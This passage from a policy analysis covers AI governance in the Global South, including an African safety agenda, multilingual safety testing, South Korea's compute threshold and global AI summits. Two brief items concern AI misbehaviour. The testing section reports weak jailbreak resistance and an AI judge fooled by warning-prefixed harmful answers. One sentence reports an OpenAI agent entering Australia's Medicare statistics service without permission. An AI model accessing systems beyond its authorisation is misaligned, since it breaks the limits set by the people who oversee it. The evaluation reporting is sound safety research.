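The paper sorts Africa's risks under the three headings of the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*. Under malicious use, it describes fraudsters in Ghana who use deepfakes to impersonate relatives in mobile-money scams, police facial recognition in Uganda, and extremist groups that use AI for propaganda. Malfunctions include errors by models trained mostly on data from Europe and America. Systemic risks include the loss of outsourced work, data centres' demand for scarce water, and electronic waste.

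They make five proposals:

- **A human-rights approach.** Governments would write laws against the misuse of AI, with protections for privacy, free expression and equal treatment. Affected communities would have a part in decisions about how organisations design and use AI.
- **An African AI safety institute.** It would test locally developed models, study large-scale risks and advise governments. It would also seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models, and argue for African priorities abroad. Kenya is the only African member of the international network of safety institutes, and the paper found no dedicated institute on the continent.
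- **Public education.** Schools, universities and online courses would teach how AI works and what can go wrong. Campaigns would help people recognise AI-generated misinformation.
- **Early-warning systems.** Software would look for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation on social media, messaging services and radio. Researchers would build benchmarks in more than 25 African languages to check how accurately and fairly it worked.
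- **An annual African Union forum.** All 55 member states would take part, under a mandate of at least ten years. The forum would publish a yearly report on risks and incidents, draft model regulations and negotiate collectively with technology companies for fairer terms and better security.

The proposed institute is the best example of a joint agenda, because staff who can test in Hausa whether a model will help with fraud have some of the skills needed to test whether it will help with a cyberattack. The forum has a good chance of happening in some form, because the African Union's AI strategy calls for an annual conference on AI safety and security.

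The early-warning system is riskier because software that monitors messaging services for dangerous falsehoods could also monitor them for criticism of the president. Segun and colleagues themselves warn that many African leaders have a poor record of tolerating opposition. The human-rights proposal would partly address this risk, but only if courts and regulators can enforce it.

The agenda also gives no costs or order of priority for its five proposals, so a government that could afford only one would learn little about which to choose. Its emphasis is clearer, since the warning system is for disinformation and none of the proposals is specifically about biological weapons.

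Encode Justice (2025), an AI advocacy group, published another mixed agenda. It calls for regional AI safety institutes, the use of AI for the UN's development goals, and a global moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons, which the group considers especially dangerous where institutions are fragile. The contributors came from eight Global South countries, according to the group's summary, *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*.

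Tech Policy Press' *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* supports giving "equal weight" to the risks that matter to developing countries, without ignoring misuse. This principle is reasonable for a summit agenda but harder to apply to a budget, because testing for biological weapons may cost far more than testing for fraud, and equal spending could mean that one of them is done badly.

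### Whether frontier risks have crowded out other harms

To show crowding out, critics need evidence that money or staff moved from present harms to frontier risks, or that new money would otherwise have gone to present harms. The narrowing of the *International AI Safety Report* is the clearest example of such a move, but it was partial, since the 2026 edition still covers job losses, fraud and threats to human autonomy.

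Joint testing by governments gives the critics less support. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used two standard benchmarks, for arithmetic problems and reading comprehension, and a third for ability in fourteen languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes described the pilot as a way to learn about joint testing, not to produce new results. A larger exercise then tested safeguards against privacy violations and ordinary crime, among other things. Neither exercise concentrated on catastrophic risks. But institutes do much of their work separately, so their full budgets would be better evidence than two joint projects.

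Outside English, testers have mostly worked on everyday harms. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that many multilingual benchmarks concentrate on subjects such as toxicity, hate speech and child safety, with little on CBRN weapons or advanced cyberattacks. This suggests that frontier risks have not simply crowded out other concerns. Most of these benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the more than 7,000 languages people speak, so there is little testing for either kind of harm in nearly all the others.

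African policy shows a similar shortage. Segun and colleagues report that only 11 of 41 African countries in one index had any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The index's researchers collected their data between November 2021 and November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, so the summits can't have caused the low activity. Governments have done more about older digital problems. Of Africa's 54 countries, 36 have data-protection laws and 39 have laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime. In the African Union's 2024 AI strategy, technical standards for safety and security are the eleventh of fifteen areas for action. The order may not be a ranking, but it gives little sign that frontier safety has displaced other priorities.

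Public opinion may not push governments strongly towards either agenda. Abungu and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Gillespie and others in which people in Brazil, China, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in richer countries did. A minister whose voters are optimistic about AI will find it hard to defend spending on its dangers, whether scams or pandemics.

The crowding out of other concerns therefore looks like a real danger in international reports and forums, where pages and meeting time are limited. It seems a weak explanation for the many gaps in African governments' work and in non-English testing. A lack of money and trained people explains more of those gaps, and would remain even if developers stopped worrying about pathogens.

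### What happened when governments tested ten languages

The larger joint exercise gives some idea of what a shared agenda can achieve. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Eight countries and the European Union took part, and Kenya was the only African participant. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025).

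The testers chose two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and five subjects: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). The English set had 699 prompts, and translating most of them into nine other languages added more than 6,000. A third AI model assessed whether each answer was safe and relevant, and people who knew the language then checked its assessments.

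On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. The report doesn't identify which model got which score. Results in other languages were generally a little worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15%. Even Mandarin and Japanese lagged, although both have plenty of text for training. The models did worst at resisting jailbreaking, especially outside English. On privacy, English unexpectedly did worse than several other languages. In Kiswahili, the two models' scores differed by as much as 31 percentage points, so a Kenyan user's protection depended heavily on which model they used.

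The AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The most common reason was that the judge counted an answer as safe because it opened with a warning, even though it went on to give the harmful information. A developer that relies on automated scoring could easily overestimate how well its safeguards work.

The Cantonese test shows that results can depend heavily on who judges the answers. Canada's team translated the prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, one prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* tested nothing, because the poem's copyright had already expired in Canada. Similar problems could arise with Telugu, an Indian language, because India did not participate.

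These results are only indicative. They come from one run in each language, with few reviewers and two models from 2024, so they are weak evidence about the models on sale now. The exercise did establish a method that other countries can copy, and it included an African language from the start.

### Choosing what to test first

Suppose a country like Kenya can pay for ten testers. Frontier developers already test in English whether their models help with biological weapons, so ten people in Nairobi would add little by repeating those tests. Far fewer people elsewhere are likely to check whether a model helps with mobile-money fraud in Kiswahili or gives dangerous medical advice in Dholuo. The testers would probably do the most good by starting with these checks, even if their government considers a pandemic the worse danger.

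A government needs only a few officials, and no laboratory, to ask a developer for evidence that its biological safeguards work in Kiswahili. The developer would find it harder to refuse if several governments asked together. A country can therefore sensibly prioritise fraud in its testing while using its diplomacy to address catastrophic risks first.

Local testers could also help with work on catastrophic risks when the danger depends on local conditions. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a country with weak controls on access to biological materials. A model's answer that seems harmless elsewhere might give an attacker there real help, and a tester in California could easily miss this.

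Such work needs people who are fluent in the language and expert in biology or cybersecurity, and few people are both. American export-control law may also restrict which foreigners can see the test questions. The Forum suggests full testing for a small group of high-priority languages, and a minimum level of safety and some targeted research for languages with little written material. Many of the 25 African languages in Segun and colleagues' plan would probably fall outside the high-priority group if languages were ranked by number of speakers and available data. A government that disagreed would have to do the testing itself or persuade the developers to change their ranking.

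## How other countries come to adopt the definitions

A government can decide for itself what to test, but it needs legal definitions to impose duties on developers, and few governments write these from scratch. South Korea's compute threshold is the same as California's. In November 2026, Australia announced plans for duties that closely resemble those in the EU and the American states. These similarities suggest borrowing but don't prove it, because governments studying the same models and dangers might reach the same answer independently.

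### Routes of adoption

| Route | How a definition travels | Evidence that would separate it from independent agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a statute | Officials take a number or wording from another country's law | They cite the law, or repeat its arbitrary details and mistakes |
| Pull of a large market | Companies must meet the large market's rules to sell there, so they accept or request the same rules at home | Exporters lobby for the rule; countries that sell more to that market adopt it sooner |
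| One company policy worldwide | A developer uses the same thresholds and safeguards everywhere | Users get the same protection in countries that have no such law |
| Technical standards | A law refers to a document from a standards body | The law names the standard, or regulators accept compliance with it as proof |
| Shared experts | The same people advise several governments | Their names appear on several projects, and the ideas appear in their earlier work |

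A shared compute threshold is fairly weak evidence that one government copied another, because governments have few realistic values to choose from. A government choosing a threshold in 2025 was unlikely to consider 10^20 or 10^30. If the realistic options were 10^24, 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27, two governments picking at random would agree a quarter of the time. Several matching details are much harder to explain by chance. New York, for example, adopted California's wording along with its figures of fifty casualties and a billion dollars.

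Lawyers call the pull of the EU's market the "Brussels effect", a phrase made famous by the law professor Anu Bradford. A company that already has to follow EU rules loses little if its home government copies them, and may prefer it, because its domestic rivals then bear the same costs. South Korea shows little sign of this effect. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026. *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수* (이 and 남, 2026) reports that Korean industry expected little extra effect at home because Korea's own law already applied, though companies expanding abroad would have to prepare. Korea also didn't choose the EU's threshold of 10^25, which would have been the more natural choice for a government following the EU market.

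Company policy is probably the fastest way for the definitions to reach other countries, and it requires no legislation. OpenAI applies its capability thresholds before releasing a model, so users in Nairobi and Paris get models that have gone through the same procedure. A company can remove a protection just as quickly, as OpenAI did for every country at once when it dropped persuasion from its main framework.

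Technical standards tend to spread procedures rather than thresholds. A commentary from NYCU, a Taiwanese university, on the Korean law expressed hope that officials would consider two international standards, ISO/IEC 23894 on managing AI risks and ISO/IEC 42001 on how an organisation should run its AI work. Neither standard specifies how much training compute makes a model dangerous.

### Nine frameworks compared

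The best evidence about shared experts comes from *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by CSIS, a Washington think tank, that compares nine frameworks as they stood in June 2026. Six are American state bills: California's SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, and unfinished bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The other three are the safety and security chapter of the EU Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments that companies signed in 2024, and Anthropic's proposal for legislators. CSIS recorded which duties each framework contains and which companies, models and harms it covers.

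The nine largely agree on procedures. All call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted version, and assess and reduce their models' risks. All except Anthropic's proposal also include security measures, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft. They agree less on other measures. The RAISE Act and the Seoul commitments do not protect whistleblowers, and of the current state bills, only Illinois's and Michigan's firmly require outside evaluation.

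They agree much less on scope. The EU applies basic duties on documentation and copyright from 10^23 operations, and systemic-risk duties from 10^25. Michigan's bill would instead cover a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if the developer had also spent over $100 million on models in the previous year. CSIS thinks the aim was to include cheap but capable models such as DeepSeek-R1. SB 1047 would have put duties on the operators of computing clusters as well as on developers. Two governments can therefore both require a safety framework but apply the requirement to quite different companies.

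CSIS doubts that the agreement on procedures comes from a Brussels effect. President Biden's executive order was the first influential document on frontier AI, and its compute threshold became a benchmark for EU negotiators. After that, largely the same people worked on several of the texts. Yoshua Bengio publicly supported SB 1047 and then chaired the EU Code's working group on technical risk mitigation. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice-chair of the Code's transparency group and co-wrote the expert report that Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. Many civil-society groups worked on both the EU Code and the state bills, in some cases with the same funders. Largely the same few companies commented on every draft.

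These overlaps show that ideas could spread easily, but not that any particular person changed a clause. Showing that would require comparing drafts from before and after the person became involved.

The choice of frameworks also makes agreement among them more likely. Six of the nine come from one country, where legislators coordinated with one another, and the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal describe duties that companies were willing to accept. Developers' own practices explain much of what spread. CSIS finds that the strictest bills failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer state bills requires this.

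CSIS describes voices from the Global South as "conspicuously absent" from this process and leaves it to other researchers to explain why. Its sample also includes no national law from Asia, Africa or Latin America. South Korea isn't in the Global South, but its law gives some idea of how a definition changes when a more distant country adopts it.

### How South Korea came to 10^26

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. NYCU compares the Act's article on large models with SB 1047. The article requires developers to manage the risks of systems trained above a compute threshold, but leaves the threshold to a presidential decree.

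South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT proposed a threshold of 10^26 in the draft decree it released in September 2025, The Asia Business Daily reported at the time. The ministry explained the figure when it opened a formal consultation on 12 November. An English translation of its press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the threshold to advances in technology and to "overseas regulatory trends", and gives the American standard as the example. An attachment cites the EU's 10^25 and California's 10^26.

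This is direct evidence of borrowing, and the dates help narrow down the source. President Trump had revoked the American order in January 2025, and Newsom did not sign SB 53 until 29 September, after the ministry had published its draft. So no American law in force contained the figure of 10^26 when Korean officials first wrote it down. They probably took it from the revoked order or from the state bills then under discussion, and by November they could cite California's new law in support.

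The ministry knew of both figures and chose the higher one, which covers fewer models and suited its stated aim of imposing only the minimum necessary requirements. In one place, the translated release makes a common mistake about units by giving the threshold as operations "per second". *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, published by the Stimson Center, an American think tank, makes the same mistake.

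### What the final decree contains

The president signed the decree on 21 January 2026, and it took effect the next day. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital laws, disputes that the threshold survived. Its entry *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* records that the final text left out the safety, transparency and enforcement provisions the ministry had announced.

The tracker is almost certainly wrong. The Korean law firm Shin & Kim's summary of the final decree places the 10^26 threshold in Article 24. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, an American government guide for exporters, describes the same test. Before the decree was final, MLex's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* reported that the government would keep it largely as drafted. The tracker mentions only starting dates and the winding-up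 of an older committee's rules, which are in the supplementary provisions, so it may be based on those provisions alone. The numbering could also cause confusion, because the threshold was in Article 23 of the draft, but Article 23 of the final decree covers the labelling of AI-generated content.

A system has to meet three conditions before the safety duties apply, as 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, explains:

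- Its training took at least 10^26 operations in total.
- It uses the most advanced AI technology.
- It could have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

Exceeding 10^26 is therefore enough to make a model a frontier model in California, but in South Korea the model must also meet two other conditions before the duties apply. Those conditions can exempt a large model, but they can't extend the duties to a dangerous small one.

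### Which models it covers and how it reaches foreign developers

According to The Asia Business Daily, no model in Korea or abroad met the compute threshold in September 2025, though the government expected some to appear. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that the government still believed no existing model met the criteria when the law took effect in January.

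Epoch AI's estimates don't fit easily with the government's January statement. CSIS, using Epoch AI's data from May 2026, lists three models above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5), all released before the Korean law took effect. The ministry may have wanted confirmed figures, or it may have decided that these models failed one of the other two conditions. Three is probably a minimum, because outsiders can't estimate the compute of every model. If the projections of ten to thirty models above 10^26 by the end of 2026 are right, the January statement is probably out of date.

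South Korean developers are much further from the threshold. Even a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, trained with about 2.9 × 10^24 operations, would need roughly 35 times as much compute to meet the first condition. For now, the safety duties in practice apply only to foreign companies.

To reach those companies, the law requires some of them to appoint a representative in South Korea. The duty applies to a company with no address or office in the country if it meets any one of these conditions:

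- Its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million).
- Its revenue from AI services was at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million).
- It had an average of at least a million Korean users a day over the last three months of the year.
- The ministry has fined it for ignoring an order.

The last condition is narrower than in the draft, which would have covered any company the ministry asked for data about an incident. The representative submits the results of the company's safety work to the minister, so officials have a contact who is subject to Korean law.

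The penalties are small. The ministry can order a company to correct a violation and fine it up to 30 million won (about $20,300) if it ignores the order. A company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won earns that in about 16 minutes. The ministry is also holding off on fines and most investigations for at least a year, except in cases such as deaths or serious human rights violations. A large developer would probably comply to protect its reputation and its relationship with the government, with the fine hardly a factor.

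Koreans disagreed about whether the draft did too little or too much. Lee (2025) reported in *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* that civil-society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry feared for its competitiveness. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, criticised the Act's "blunt regulatory triggers" and broad definitions. The civil-society groups have the better case on the safety duties for the largest models, since the government itself said these duties applied to nobody on the first day. Industry had more reason to worry about the rest of the law, which also covers ordinary generative AI.

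### Countries that left the number out

Other governments have borrowed procedures or vocabulary without taking a compute threshold.

| Country | Instrument | What it shares with earlier rules | What it changed or declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Government plan, November 2026 | Risk assessment, outside evaluation, incident reports, published frameworks | No compute threshold so far |
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023, which the Senate approved in December 2024 | Risk levels and the term "systemic risk", as in the EU | No compute threshold; adds payment to copyright holders |
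| Vietnam | AI law, December 2025 | Stricter duties for higher-risk systems | Three risk levels; no compute threshold in the statute |
| Kazakhstan | AI law, November 2025 | Risk levels and a list of banned uses, as in the EU | No compute threshold in the statute |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, May 2025 | Support for international norms | No compute threshold and no penalties |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines, November 2025 | An AI safety institute and voluntary commitments | No new AI law; a risk classification based on harm in India |

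In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics service without permission, according to White in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the new rules and a new regulator on 10 November, The Straits Times reported in *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). This local incident explains why the government acted, but not why it chose duties so similar to those CSIS found elsewhere. It probably borrowed them, although a government that had just suffered a break-in could easily have thought of incident reports without foreign help.

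Australia's plan describes frontier companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). This definition doesn't go out of date as a numerical threshold does, but companies can't tell from it whether they are covered. The government intends to settle the detailed criteria later, so Australia could still adopt the 10^26 compute threshold.

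Brazil's Senate approved the country's AI bill in December 2024, which is why some descriptions call it passed, but the bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, which must also approve it before it can become law. The Senate's text adopts the EU Act's term "systemic risk" without the compute threshold, which a developer can check for itself. It refers instead to significant effects on individual and social rights, so regulators would have to judge each system by its effects. That fits a country more worried about discrimination than about pathogens, but it makes it harder to predict which systems the law would cover.

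Officials can also study a foreign threshold and decide against it. In October 2025, *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025), published on the Vietnamese Ministry of Justice's Electronic Portal, explained the Korean law to Vietnamese readers. Two months later, Vietnam's National Assembly passed a law built around risk levels, with no threshold like South Korea's. The article is evidence that Vietnamese officials knew of the Korean law, but it does not show that they copied it.

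Japan and India went furthest in declining to adopt the definitions. Japan's law relies on cooperation. The government can investigate harm and give advice, but it cannot fine anyone. India's guidelines rely mainly on existing laws, such as those on data protection and consumer rights. Neither country needs a precise definition of a frontier model, because neither imposes legal duties specific to such models. If either later makes its rules compulsory, it will have to choose a threshold, as South Korea did.

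### When no domestic model reaches the threshold

Copying a threshold such as 10^26 saves less work than it might seem, because a country also needs guidance on how to apply it. The Korean ministry drafted two formal notices and five sets of guidelines alongside the decree. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the safety guidelines offer three ways to measure training compute: theoretical estimates, statistical methods and records from the hardware.

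Compatibility is a bigger benefit, since companies might launch last in a small market with its own required calculation. But South Korea's two extra conditions reduce this benefit, because a developer also has to work out whether Korean officials would consider its technology advanced enough and its effects serious enough.

Adopting a threshold from abroad also leaves a government dependent on tests done elsewhere. South Korea can require a foreign developer to submit its risk assessment but can't easily check the results. It is better placed than most countries because the Korea AI Safety Institute develops evaluation methods. Even so, the institute's *AI Safety Assessment* takes its examples of serious risks from "global discussions", and they are familiar ones: help with chemical or biological weapons, and models that escape human oversight.

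Countries can also lose access to the best models. In August 2026, Ha Jung-woo, the new vice-chairman of South Korea's presidential AI council, warned that American export controls on these models could return at any time (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). If they did, Korean testers might lose access to a model that criminals abroad could still use against Korean targets. Ha proposed that South Korea keep building its own AI. If that succeeded, the threshold would eventually apply to Korean companies too.

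How well a law with a borrowed threshold covers local harms depends on what else the law contains. South Korea has separate duties for "high-impact" AI, which have no compute threshold. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, an English translation of the law, lists areas such as school assessment and decisions about public services, and Shin & Kim also lists recruitment and loan screening. A small model that wrongly refuses loans could therefore fall under the law, but the government counts only fully automated systems as high-impact and said in January that no Korean service yet qualified. Of the law's three main sets of duties, only the transparency rules for generative AI clearly applied to anyone at the start.

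A poorer country that borrowed only the 10^26 threshold would have a law on frontier AI that covered no local company, did nothing about fraud committed with small models and depended on foreign developers to report honestly. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". His warning applies more strongly where the government can't test those models either.

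The copy can also become outdated without anyone noticing. If California's legislature lowered its threshold to 10^25 because algorithms had improved, South Korea's would stay at 10^26 until Korean officials amended the decree, which they could do without a new act of parliament. Other countries have no vote on California's threshold, and one that wrote the number into a statute would have to pass another law to match the change.

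## Being invited to a forum and shaping its agenda

Kenya and Malawi have no vote on California's compute threshold, but they may have a seat at an AI summit or a United Nations meeting. What a seat is worth depends on what a government can do with it. There are five degrees of participation:

- Being invited: a delegation attends, and the country's name may go on the final statement.
- Speaking: its ministers or experts address the meeting or comment on a draft.
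- Setting the agenda: it helps choose the subjects, such as pathogens, loan fraud or both.
- Drafting: it writes or amends the text that others will sign.
- Blocking or following up: it can stop a text it opposes, or make others account later for what they promised.

Influence over the agenda begins with the third of these. The degrees don't always come in order, since a powerful state that had no part in drafting a text can still block it by refusing to sign.

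### Bletchley and Seoul

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union took part in the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023 (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). They included Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Britain called the meeting and chose its subject, how to develop frontier AI safely (UK government, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park*, 2023).

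The declaration defines frontier AI in almost the same words that British officials had used in their paper for the summit. It expresses particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and also calls bias, privacy and fairness critically important. It accepts that countries may classify risks according to "national circumstances", which left Kenya free to write its own risk categories but gave it no say in those of others.

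On the second day, a smaller group discussed testing, the question closest to capability thresholds. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Most of the governments that had signed the declaration are not on the list, including China, India and all the African and Latin American signatories. The participants agreed that governments should see that models undergo outside tests before and after release. They also planned to share results, where they safely could, with countries where a model would be in use, and to help developing countries build their own testing capacity.

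Britain and South Korea co-hosted the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The signatories of the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) include Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India and Indonesia. China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreement, as MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported.

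The Seoul summit came closer than any other to letting countries without frontier developers help write a threshold. But the New Delhi Declaration, issued 21 months later, contains no shared thresholds, and companies have continued to set their own.

One likely reason is that nobody was responsible for following up. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the series has no central secretariat and no way to track whether governments have kept their promises from one summit to the next. Rwanda could sign the pledge on thresholds, but it had no meeting at which to ask what had been done about it.

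### Paris and New Delhi

Participants from over 100 countries came to Paris for the AI Action Summit in February 2025, according to its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). France widened the programme to include subjects such as culture and the future of work, and India helped organise the event. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, credits India and the African Union with an active part in shaping the results.

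Fifty-eight countries signed the Paris statement, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counts 64 signatories, including bodies such as the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, and a British spokesperson complained that the text had too little practical content on global governance. The American refusal did more damage because it left the statement without the support of the government with the most power over frontier developers.

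The New Delhi summit, in February 2026, was the first in the Global South and the first that people could attend without an invitation. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports 600,000 recorded participants, compared with just over 1,000 in Paris and 100 at Bletchley. Nearly all of them were visitors rather than negotiators, so the number of endorsements is a better measure of breadth. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations had adopted the declaration, including the United States and China. Later endorsements brought the total to 91.

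An official copy of the text that the AI Impact Summit (2026) adopted lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Twelve of the countries are African, compared with three at Bletchley. But Nigeria, which had joined both the Bletchley and Seoul statements, isn't on the list, and neither is South Africa.

As host, India replaced the programme with one organised around seven "chakras", or pillars: skills, access for social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, sharing AI resources, and economic growth. Under most of them, the signatories "take note" of something voluntary, such as a charter on spreading access to AI or a collection of successful uses for other countries to copy. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) observes that the summit created no means of enforcement.

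In a little over two years, India went from guest at Bletchley to co-organiser in Paris to host of its own summit. Its experience suggests that hosting is the surest way for a non-frontier country to set a summit's agenda. The benefit to other countries in the Global South was less certain, because they were still guests. Hickok and colleagues make a similar point about civil-society groups, which had official sessions but could not attend on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and company executives. They call this a "participation paradox", in which organisers increasingly invite such groups to speak but keep them out of decisions.

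### Did breadth cost New Delhi its attention to frontier risk?

*Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American think tank IAPS, has the main evidence that India shaped the summit's agenda. Governments named frontier AI and its dangers at Bletchley and Seoul, but the New Delhi Declaration doesn't mention frontier AI, and much of its language comes from older UN resolutions. At Seoul, companies promised to set limits on intolerable risk and to stop if they couldn't stay within them. In New Delhi, they promised to share anonymised information about how people use AI and to improve testing in different languages. At the same event, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away.

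Attention to frontier risk plainly fell, but the larger guest list only partly explains why. The decline had begun in Paris, where the host was a rich country. American policy had also changed. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation in New Delhi, had told the UN Security Council five months earlier that worry about existential risk was an "ideological fixation". The United States would probably not have signed a declaration with strong language on frontier risk even if only 28 countries had attended.

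Several companies had also still not published the frameworks they promised in Seoul, according to IAPS. The New Delhi pledge on languages is modest, but it addresses a problem that matters in Nairobi, where a model's safeguards may work less well in Kiswahili than in English.

Other critics think that breadth didn't gain much for the Global South either. Alanoca and Okolo see the New Delhi summit as continuing a shift from Paris, in which governments turned from safety and governance towards innovation and national champions. The Indian government announced over $250 billion in infrastructure pledges. If these critics are right, the attention taken from frontier risk went mostly to investment, and little went to the fraud and biased systems that people in poorer countries already face.

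### The plans for Geneva

The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Switzerland's government set the summit's direction on 12 August 2026, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to coordinate it. The two priorities are prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million francs and rules out sponsor influence on the agenda.

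These priorities are broad enough to include capability thresholds or to ignore them. Other governments can still affect the choice through preparatory events and consultations, which are open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). A ministry that wants the Seoul pledge back on the agenda would do better to raise it there than in a five-minute speech in June. Switzerland also expects to work with the United Arab Emirates, which will host in 2028 (Swissinfo, 2026), and this gives one more non-frontier country an early say.

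### Expert reports and joint testing

The Bletchley countries also agreed to support a scientific report on frontier AI, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments nominate experts to the panel that advises on it, so a Kenyan or Indian nominee can comment on a draft, but the independent experts who write the report, led by Yoshua Bengio, decide what it includes. No government could veto their decision to drop bias and privacy from the 2026 edition.

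The report sets no thresholds, but its three risk categories (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks) are used more widely than those in any summit declaration. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July 2026 meeting of officials and experts, where participants noted that these categories appear in Chinese AI law. Segun, Adams and colleagues used the same three headings for their African agenda. A nominee who persuades the report's writers to include a harm, or to move it to another heading, might therefore achieve more than a minister who signs a declaration.

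The network of AI safety institutes is smaller, and in January 2025 China was not a member. Its members then were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU's AI Office. All of them except Kenya had been in the group that discussed testing on the second day of the Bletchley summit.

Kenya is unusual in the network because it joined without a dedicated institute like the British or American ones. Its part in the joint tests in ten languages was a form of drafting, because Kenyan reviewers helped establish how to judge whether a Kiswahili answer is safe, and other testers can reuse the method. The reviewers had no say in how unsafe a model must be before its developer withholds it, because the network's members test models but leave that decision to companies and national laws.

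### The United Nations

Countries without frontier developers have had the most influence over process at the UN. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations that created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the General Assembly approved both by consensus in August 2025. Diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could take part, and La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported several thousand people from over 170 countries.

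The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. The panel's first report covers seven areas, from security to child safety and the economy, so it includes several harms that the *International AI Safety Report* had set aside. The chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. The panel can therefore describe risk categories that governments may copy, but it won't recommend thresholds.

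Before the dialogue, the organisers spent six months consulting governments and others and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most of the other groups, which included companies, researchers and civil society, ranked safety first. If they had more influence, many non-frontier governments would apparently ask for computers, training and skilled staff rather than rewrite the thresholds.

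Some also distrust early rules. At a Shanghai conference later that month, former Mongolian president Nambaryn Enkhbayar said that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning" (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). In his view, countries first have to be able to take part in the AI economy.

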